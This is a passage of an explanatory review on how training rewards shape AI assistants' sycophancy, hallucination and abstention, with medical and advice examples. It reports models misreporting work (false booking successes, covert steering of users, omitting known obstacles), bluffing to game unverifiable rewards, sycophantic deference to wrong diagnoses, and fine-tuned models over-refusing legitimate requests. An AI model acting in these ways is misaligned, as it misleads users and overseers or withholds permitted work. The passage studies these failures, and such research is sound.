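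Two attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding publicly available safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy setting but improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

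All the users in the experiment were simulated. The researchers chose settings where they expected this kind of failure and designed users who would reward it, so the results show what exploitable feedback can produce, not how often customers give it. The same harms appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The researchers cited a user study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but others have since reported bugs in its code, which weakens that evidence.

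### How real users rate conversations that could mislead them

Anthropic has looked at the ratings its own users give. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, and find those with the potential to disempower people. A conversation had this potential if it could lead a user to hold false beliefs, leave value judgements to the assistant, or hand over personal decisions and actions to it.

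False beliefs matter most for the accuracy of advice. In some conversations, the assistant endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Severe cases involving false beliefs were more common than severe cases of the other two kinds, but they occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The potential for harm was concentrated in non-technical subjects such as relationships, lifestyle and health.

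The researchers then examined conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower than to the average conversation, for all three kinds. Training on these ratings could therefore reinforce the behaviour.

The ratings alone don't prove that training on them would make an assistant more disempowering. People who confide in an assistant may click thumbs-up more readily whatever it replies, but training depends on which of several replies to the same message scores higher. Sharma, McCain and colleagues came closer to making that comparison, using artificial prompts. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the more disempowering reply the higher score.

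The researchers mostly measured potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person did next. In a few cases, though, users came back after sending personal messages that the assistant had drafted and expressed regrets such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft arrived could not have reflected that regret.

Conversations with this potential became more common in the feedback data over the year, especially after May 2025. The researchers can't say whether the cause was a change in the models, in the people who submit feedback, or in how much users trust the assistant. They also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to it.

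### What developers have measured since

Developers now test for sycophancy, and most of their published comparisons show improvement. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a benchmark results page from Wizwand, lists a prevalence score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and scores of 5.2 and 4 for two versions of GPT-5. According to *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online assessment of company claims, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the technical report that accompanies the model, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but expressed a reservation about "wet blanket" responses.

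At least one of these measurements concerns personal advice. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 shows reduced sycophancy but faces subagent refusals*, an automated news summary, reports that Anthropic found less sycophancy in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6 when users asked for relationship advice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 describes its results on user wellbeing, bias and integrity as broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. That comparison doesn't show how often the model would correct the patient about his medicines.

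Each company chose its own test and compared a new model with one of its older ones, so the scores can't rank one company's models against another's. Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes Stanford University research into how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Three weaknesses grew worse, including agreeing with users. This finding and the improvements the companies report may both be right, since a model can improve on its developer's test questions and still agree with users more on others.

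The chapters on safety, health, hallucination and alignment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give no sycophancy score, but the card reports tests of a related failure, misreporting work to the user. In one test, the model needs a search tool that is unavailable, much as the booking tool was broken in the simulated-user experiment. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The improvement did not fully carry over to the GPT-6.2 models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

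### Can a poor result stop a release?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. These tests are part of its controls on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI does not mention sycophancy in that context.

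OpenAI released a more recent update despite measuring a loss of accuracy. On 29 October 2026, it changed GPT-6 Luna, the model that serves ChatGPT's free users. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* quotes the company as aiming for more concise answers and less excessively flattering language. Infobae reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's metrics, though fewer than the August model. Scores also fell on OpenAI's tests of health advice.

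| Test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The update also shortened the average answer by about 12%, which left less room for facts and warnings. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, but this may not cancel the whole effect, and the company did not test the reduction in flattery separately from the reduction in length. The results therefore don't show that flattery had been keeping the model accurate. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, models trained to sound cold made few extra errors and sometimes made fewer than the originals.

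OpenAI's 2026 announcement of the change included no comparison showing how much flattery had fallen, as the news site Mixed pointed out. The company did measure accuracy that year, which it had not done when it described a change in sycophancy in 2025. Neither episode therefore shows how accuracy and sycophancy change together in a deployed model.

### What companies say about rewarding approval

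OpenAI's two 2025 accounts contain no promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. The company said it would revise how it collects and weights feedback, but it still called the thumbs signal "often useful". The training chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card describes reinforcement learning for reasoning in general terms and does not mention user ratings, so readers can't tell how much weight those ratings now carry. Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic are more critical of the practice. They write that human feedback still plays a central part in training assistants, and that their findings may expose a weakness in relying on short-term preferences.

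In October 2026, according to Tom's Guide, Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had concealed features that make ChatGPT extraordinarily accommodating in order to keep people on the platform.

OpenAI also tests new models on conversations in which users flagged a factual error, whether or not they liked the answer. It gives the same conversations to a new model and counts how often the model makes that error or any other. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the conversations come only from users who noticed something was wrong, and a patient who believed a false reassurance would not have flagged it.

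## Why do models guess when unsure, and can a reward stop it?

A model can invent an answer even when the user isn't hoping for a particular one. For example, a nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a rarely used drug wants the correct number, but the model may make one up. The usual way of scoring models encourages this because it gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Rewards that penalise wrong answers do make models guess less, at least on short questions with known answers. But they also lead models to give fewer correct answers, and if the penalty is too high, the model may stop answering altogether.

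### The errors that pretraining leaves

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised account, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature*. According to both versions, such errors originate in pretraining and persist because of how developers score models.

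To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell them from plausible false ones. The researchers make this precise by using the model as a classifier. Let $|V|$ be the number of valid statements and $|E|$ the number of plausible errors. In a test where half the items are valid and half are randomly chosen errors, the model "accepts" an item if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If this rule sorts a share $e$ of the items wrongly, the share of errors in the text that the model generates is at least

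$$2e-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the share of the model's own output and the share of real text that clear the same probability cut-off. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions simply by rescaling its probabilities. The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for instance, has 364 wrong dates for every right one. A model that sorts 10% of items wrongly will therefore generate errors at least about 20% of the time, even if its training text contained none.

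True and false statements are easier to tell apart when the facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, than when they are arbitrary, as with birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. By the same reasoning, a model is fairly unlikely to make up the dose of a common painkiller, but more likely to make up details of a drug interaction described in a single case report.

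Medical facts are less arbitrary than birthdays, since drugs of the same class often interact in similar ways, so the bound may overstate the problem in medicine. The bound also doesn't explain every fabrication. Models have often fabricated references even though most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way neural networks store such facts. Naboulsi's comparison of training stages suggests that fine-tuning also contributes.

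The bound applies to models that reproduce the distribution of their training text. If that text leaves such a model 60% sure of one dose and 40% sure of another, the model will give the less likely dose in 40% of its replies. Later training can make the model give only the more likely dose, or neither. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could never hallucinate if it answered only the questions in a fixed database and replied "I don't know" to all others.

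### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) compares the usual tests of language models to a multiple-choice exam, in which a blank earns nothing but a wild guess may be right. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero, even if the model is picking a date at random for someone's birthday. Of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine marked answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a graded scale on which "I don't know" might still score below an answer containing errors.

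Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose between models, data and training methods. As a result, they tend to pass over cautious models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The effect is more direct when a developer uses the same marking scheme as a verifiable reward, because training then reinforces lucky guesses.

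Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple remedy for guessing. The remedy has the model answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagree. The table shows accuracy and a score that deducts one point for each wrong answer, both without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Score with errors deducted, without and with the check |
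|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

For all four models, a developer would reject the check if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they deducted points for errors.

### How confident should a model be before it answers?

Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect

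$$p-(1-p)L$$

from answering. This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$, so that fraction is the confidence threshold, $t$. Turned round, a developer who wants the model to answer only above confidence $t$ should charge

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

for an error. A threshold of 50% calls for a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% for a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

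Suppose the model is 60% sure of its answer to the nurse's question about the maximum dose. With no penalty for errors, guessing earns 0.6 points on average, so the model should guess. With a penalty of 3, guessing earns $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$ points on average, so the model should abstain. Guessing and abstaining earn the same on average at a penalty of 1.5. A developer can create the same incentive as the penalty of 3 without deducting points, by awarding 0.75 points for "I don't know" and zero for an error.

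The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift, and that overstating such a limit is worse than a small mistake in helping a student study. They propose stating the penalty in the question, as some human exams do, so that one model can limit its guesses to cases where guessing is harmless.

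### What training does to calibration

OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 are the best-known evidence that training after pretraining can damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options closely matched how often those options were right. After reinforcement learning, the match was worse. Kalai and colleagues, who reprint OpenAI's plots, explain that the pretraining objective naturally leads to good calibration, and that reinforcement learning replaces this objective with another. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the plots show the model's internal probabilities for four options, not the confidence it expresses in a full answer.

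More recently, in *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Across four sets of factual questions, with no documents to consult, the average share of correct answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7%. Wrong answers rose by more, from 53.1% to 63.3%, because the model had abstained on about 15% of the questions before training and on almost none afterwards.

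The training algorithm makes this outcome likely. GRPO, which most experiments in this section use, draws several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains a correct answer and an "I don't know", the abstention scores below the average and becomes rarer. If it contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score the same and nothing changes, so this reward never makes abstention more common.

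Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer may not be enough to restore its caution. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical examination questions and difficult science questions, and announced penalties of up to 100 points for an error. At 100 points, answering is justified only above 99% confidence. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, so their expected scores soon fell below zero as the penalty rose. They would have scored zero by never answering.

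The four models in Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* study reacted more to the stated penalty, abstaining more often as it rose. Announcing a penalty of 1 improved GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, but all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9. The studies' different questions may explain the gap, since missing knowledge of an obscure fact might be easier for a model to detect than a mistake in its own reasoning. Both studies tested models from 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

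A model that fails to abstain may still have the information it needs to do so. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary context. Just before each reply, they compared the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention. When this comparison was used to tell an answerable question from an unanswerable one, it was right about 81% of the time. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

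The researchers traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small share of each model's components (a median of about 5%). Components that favour answering act early, and those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the choice. A small classifier that used these components' activity as input improved the decision by 12.2 percentage points and reduced needless abstentions. This suggests that training could make models abstain more wisely without teaching them new facts. The results don't show that earlier training caused the problem, because all ten models had already been through instruction training.

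### When a checkable reward teaches a model to bluff

A verifiable reward avoids the raters' errors, but a checker can often confirm one answer and not its opposite. For example, a test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing every test doesn't prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied the effect of rewarding the claim that nobody can check.

In their programming task, a model sees a short program and answers either "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails. The reward pays $r$ points if that input really exposes a bug, and $b$ points for every "correct", with no check at all. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model's attempts to find the bug succeed with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so bluffing pays better whenever

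$$\frac{pr}{b}<1$$

A reward for medical answers could have the same gap. Suppose it gives one point for calling two medicines safe together, unless something proves otherwise, and one point for naming an interaction that a checker can confirm. If the model names the right interaction on 60% of its attempts, a warning about a dangerous pair earns an average of 0.6 points, while reassurance earns 1. Warning earns more on average only if a confirmed interaction is worth more than 1.67 points.

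Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on programs, on logic puzzles with a similar structure, and on school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if, at the end, the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed, while most runs well below 1 did.

When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. Bluffs get more reward at first and displace honest attempts, but the checker rewards only successful attempts, so $p$ rises during training. At a ratio of 0.95 on one set of logic puzzles, honesty fell sharply in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The researchers also trained with a "lottery" that rewarded attempts at random, at the same average rate, regardless of success, and honesty collapsed in all four of those runs. A model can therefore recover from a reward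 that slightly favors bluffing if the checker tracks real success.

Raising the reward for honest attempts doesn't always help. When the researchers set the reward ratio to 3, two programming models became more likely to call correct programs buggy. The share of correct programs they recognised fell during training from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. In medicine, the same error would mean false alarms about medicines that are safe to take together. It worked better to start with a high reward and lower it once the model had improved. On harder logic puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a reward ratio where models trained from scratch fell to between 4% and 15%.

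The collapsed models still represented the truth internally. A simple classifier, fitted to the activations of one model before reinforcement learning, could separate the two kinds of logic puzzle in all ten collapsed versions. Liang and colleagues saw something similar in their shopping assistant, whose claims became less accurate than the information it had. But all of Bottman and Oblomkov's models were small, and several results for programs come from a single run. They also designed the reward to encourage bluffing, so the experiments can't show how often developers do this by accident.

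### Paying a model to abstain

The remedy that follows from the threshold is to score "I don't know" below a correct answer but above a wrong one. If a correct answer earns $c$ points, an abstention $a$ and a wrong answer $w$, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds $(a-w)/(c-w)$. Three groups of researchers have trained models on versions of this scoring rule.

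| Experiment | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | +1 | 0 | −λ, with λ from 0 to 20 | 0% to 95% |
| Jha and colleagues | +1 | −0.95 to 0.3 | −1 | 2.5% to 65% |

Wei and colleagues compared their three-valued reward with the right-or-wrong reward described earlier. The next table shows the Llama model's averages over the four question sets. The share of abstentions is calculated from the other two figures.

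| Setting | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With retrieved documents, before this training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With retrieved documents, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
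| With retrieved documents, three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With documents, training with the three-valued reward produced about 8 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than training with the right-or-wrong reward, but also about 29 fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a quarter of the benefit from a correct one. An RLHF baseline changed the share of wrong answers by less than five percentage points in either setting. Retrieval alone doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the documents sometimes lack the answer.

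Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation and varied the penalty to see how much it controls a model's caution. They first trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, its errors fell below 2%. It abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so it was not abstaining at random.

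The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model on hard competition mathematics. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and left 87.6% of answers correct, barely below the original level. They report the same trade-off on medical examination questions and on a second medical set that the model had not trained on.

### The price of caution

A heavier penalty prevented fewer errors for each correct answer lost. At a penalty of 10, the mathematics model got only 2.75% of the problems wrong, but it abstained on 34%. Its share of correct answers fell from about 89% to about 63%, so it gave up roughly 26 correct answers per 100 problems to avoid about 9 errors. This is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, but many of the people who got no answer would otherwise have received a correct one.

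Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* that the same reward could have a mild effect on one model and a ruinous effect on another. They kept the penalty for errors at 1 and varied the reward for answering "I don't know" to four-option questions from medical entrance exams. The table shows the results for IBM's Granite (2 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen (4 billion).

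| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% |

The top row matches what the threshold predicts. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, exactly the confidence required at a reward of −0.5, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing.

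Granite's collapse in the bottom row also makes sense. Before training, it answered 46.8% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an option, so answering everything would have earned it slightly less than zero, compared with 0.3 for constant abstention. Qwen was right 67.5% of the time and could have earned 0.35 by answering everything. Granite could have earned slightly more than 0.3 by answering only the questions it was surest of, since its results in the row above would have earned 0.32 under the bottom row's more generous reward. But a model has little to gain from learning to answer selectively when constant abstention earns nearly as much.

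Bottman and Oblomkov apply the same comparison to abstention on school mathematics. Here "I don't know" always receives the same reward, so the model bluffs by claiming not to know an answer it does know. For a model that answers correctly with probability $p$, they calculate that this becomes a danger at a penalty of $p/(1-p)$. Their model was right 70% of the time, which puts the threshold at 2.3. It kept answering in the single run with a penalty of about 3, but collapsed into abstention in both runs with a penalty of about 9.

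A model that collapses into abstaining on almost everything sometimes recovers. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment with a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 of training and fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything and did not recover. A developer therefore can't simply set the penalty to match the harm an error would do, because a model that isn't yet good enough may learn only to abstain.

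Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to abstain, because it can reinforce only answers that the model already gives sometimes. On mathematics problems without answer options, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training, and never after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues solved this problem by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the problems, answered 35% correctly and answered 26% incorrectly.

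That result is weaker than it looks, because this model solved only 57% of the problems it attempted, while the one that never abstained solved 66%. It had learned to abstain, but apparently not when it should. Fine-tuning on random abstentions may be the cause, since it doesn't teach the model to link "I don't know" with difficult questions. Labelling the problems that the model had previously failed as "I don't know" worked even worse. These percentages are rough, because the researchers tested on only about 100 questions.

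### Rewarding honest statements of confidence

A reward for abstaining trains the model to answer only above one level of confidence, but people who ask the same question can need different levels. A nurse with a pharmacist next door may prefer "I don't know" to an answer that is 80% likely to be right, while a doctor on a remote expedition may want the answer. If the model stated its confidence truthfully, each of them could decide whether to use the answer.

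A reward can encourage this if it uses a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the best policy is to report the probability one actually has. The Brier score is a common example. Let $q$ be the stated confidence and $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model loses $(q-y)^2$ points. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average loss is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

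which is smallest when $q=p$. For the dosing answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 60% loses 0.24 points on average, 90% loses 0.33 and 100% loses 0.40. The formula charges heavily for confident errors, and this outweighs the gain from sounding sure when the answer is right.

Many natural-looking rules don't give a model its highest expected score for stating its true confidence. Suppose a developer awards $q$ points for a right answer and deducts $q$ points for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is $q(2p-1)$. At $p = 60\%$, that is $0.2q$, so the model would do best to claim complete certainty.

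The Brier score is also unsafe as the only reward. A model could give an absurd dose, state 0% confidence in it and receive no penalty. Adding one point for a correct answer removes this flaw. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct receives an average total reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states its true probability.

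The experimental evidence is weaker than the mathematical argument. Mohamadi and colleagues compared Reinforced Hesitation on mathematics problems with a stated-confidence model based on work by Damani and colleagues, which abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below the threshold. The two methods did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation did better when they did, especially when the penalty was high. This comparison comes from the developers of Reinforced Hesitation, and it tests stated confidence only as a way to decide when to abstain, not as information for a person who has to weigh the answer.

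They also tried to train a single model that adjusts to whatever penalty the prompt states. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did worse than separate models trained for each penalty. For now, a developer who wants a cautious medical assistant would do better to train it to be cautious than to rely on an instruction in the prompt.

### From exam questions to advice

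Every experiment in this section that trained a model to abstain used questions with a known answer, and a program or another model could sort the replies into right, wrong and "I don't know". Advice can rarely be sorted this way, because one reply can contain many claims. Suppose a reply about the nurse's drug contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is only 36%. A reward that treats any error as a wrong answer and requires 75% confidence would make the model abstain, even though most of its claims were true.

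Scoring each claim separately would avoid this, but if false claims lose points and missing ones don't, the model can protect its score by leaving out whatever it is less sure of. In its answer to the patient asking about two medicines, it might leave out the warning. The reward would also have to penalize dangerous omissions, which requires a list of what the answer should contain.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are incomplete. A good adviser can also hedge, give a range, or ask which of two drugs with similar names the nurse means. A reward for answering short questions gives a model no practice in any of these. If another part of training rewards what raters like, it may undo some of the model's caution, because raters mark down hedged answers.

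Abstention is more useful when another model or a person then takes up the question. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle first to the model trained with a penalty of 10. Whenever a model declined, they passed the puzzle to a less cautious one, ending with the model trained with no penalty. This sequence solved 88.1% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 attempts. They suggest that a model could pass questions to human experts in the same way. The three-valued rewards don't train models to refer people elsewhere, because they give a bare "I don't know" the same score as a reply that tells the patient to ring a pharmacist before taking both medicines.

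## How accurate is medical, legal and financial advice, and is the reward to blame?

Assistants make serious errors in medicine and law, but tests of finished models can't show whether a reward caused them. A finished model reflects its pretraining, its fine-tuning and several rewards, and none of the tests below compared two versions that differed only in the reward. Two experiments on small models did change the reward, and in both the answers got worse in some way. One rewarded correct answers to medical questions, and unsupported claims in the explanations nearly doubled. The other rewarded text that looked like a lawyer's, and the model mostly stopped giving a verdict. Neither experiment rewarded people's approval.

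### False letters about familiar drugs

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models would write something false when they had the knowledge to reject it. They used pairs of brand and generic drug names, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, and asked models to write a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. Both names in a pair refer to the same drug, so an honest letter could not make that case.

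GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B wrote it for 47. Even Llama3-70B, which refused most often, refused for only 21. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain this, because some of the same researchers found in an earlier study that all five models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly. But they tested this separately, not in the conversations that produced the letters.

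Such a letter could harm the patient who asks about his two medicines if they are the same drug under two names. He might think they are different, take both, and double his dose.

Changing the prompt removed much of the problem. When the researchers told the models they could refuse, GPT-4o and GPT-4 rejected more than 60% of the requests. When the prompt also reminded them to consider how the two drug names were related, both models refused 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. Llama3-70B did so for 92% and GPT-4o-mini for 62%. Llama3-8B also refused far more often, but mostly without explaining that the two drugs were the same, which would leave a patient unaware of the double dose.

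The researchers then fine-tuned the two smaller models on 300 examples of well-explained refusals and tested them on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not among the examples. Refusals rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama3-8B, and most now gave the correct reason. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

The fine-tuned models also refused some legitimate requests. The researchers gave them 20 reasonable writing tasks, half of them based on real drug safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini completed 15 and Llama3-8B completed 12. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe this as a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. Twenty requests are too few to estimate the refusal rate well, but a model that declines a quarter or more of valid requests could refuse to write a genuine safety warning.

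The researchers blame training that puts helpfulness ahead of honesty. This is plausible, but they varied only the prompt and the fine-tuning examples, not the reward. They also asked the models for a piece of writing rather than advice, so the models may have treated the false claim as part of the assignment. The models might have answered correctly if asked directly whether the two drugs differ. They date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may refuse more often.

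### A specialist's wrong diagnosis

Misleading hints still affect newer models. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave 200 diagnostic cases to five assistants that were publicly available in March 2026: ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Half of the cases included an image. They gave each assistant every case three times, in separate conversations. The first prompt contained no hint. In the second, they wrote that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a particular wrong diagnosis, and in the third, they attributed the same diagnosis to a radiologist.

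The assistants were right in 58.8% of cases on average without a hint, and in 35.5% when given the radiologist's supposed opinion. Gemini had the best score without a hint, 65.0%, but its score halved with the opinion. DeepSeek's score fell the least, by 15.5 points to 44.0%. ChatGPT adopted the radiologist's wrong diagnosis in about 52% of the cases it had diagnosed correctly without a hint. Attributing the hint to a radiologist roughly tripled the odds that an assistant would follow it.

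The assistants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without a hint, their average confidence was 89.6, about 31 points higher than their accuracy. With the radiologist's opinion, confidence fell to 76.7, but accuracy fell further, and the gap widened to 41 points. The assistants were also no longer more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so a dentist couldn't have used the stated confidence to find the cases in which the hint had misled an assistant.

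It is less clear that the assistants were wrong to defer. The radiologist in this test was always wrong, but real radiologists are usually right, and a model that diagnoses 59% of cases correctly would often do better by deferring to one. The test included no cases with a correct hint, so it could not measure how much deference helps. The results fit the earlier finding that models give weight to any source the prompt presents as reliable, a tendency that need not come from a reward for pleasing users.

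The researchers also switched off extended reasoning and web search, asked each question once, and worked entirely in Turkish. Results from other set-ups vary widely. Geduk and colleagues cite one study of clinical cases that found sycophancy in 7.1% of responses and another, on medical and mathematical questions, that found it in 58.2%. The studies differed in the type of hint, the number of turns and the definition of sycophancy, so no single rate describes medical advice in general.

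### Good answers that don't reach the patient

An assistant that can produce the right answer can still fail to help the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They then chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

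The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Listed in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

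The control group was better at naming a relevant condition than all three groups that used a model, with 1.76 times the odds. The groups did not differ significantly on the more important question of what to do, and most participants in every group chose wrongly.

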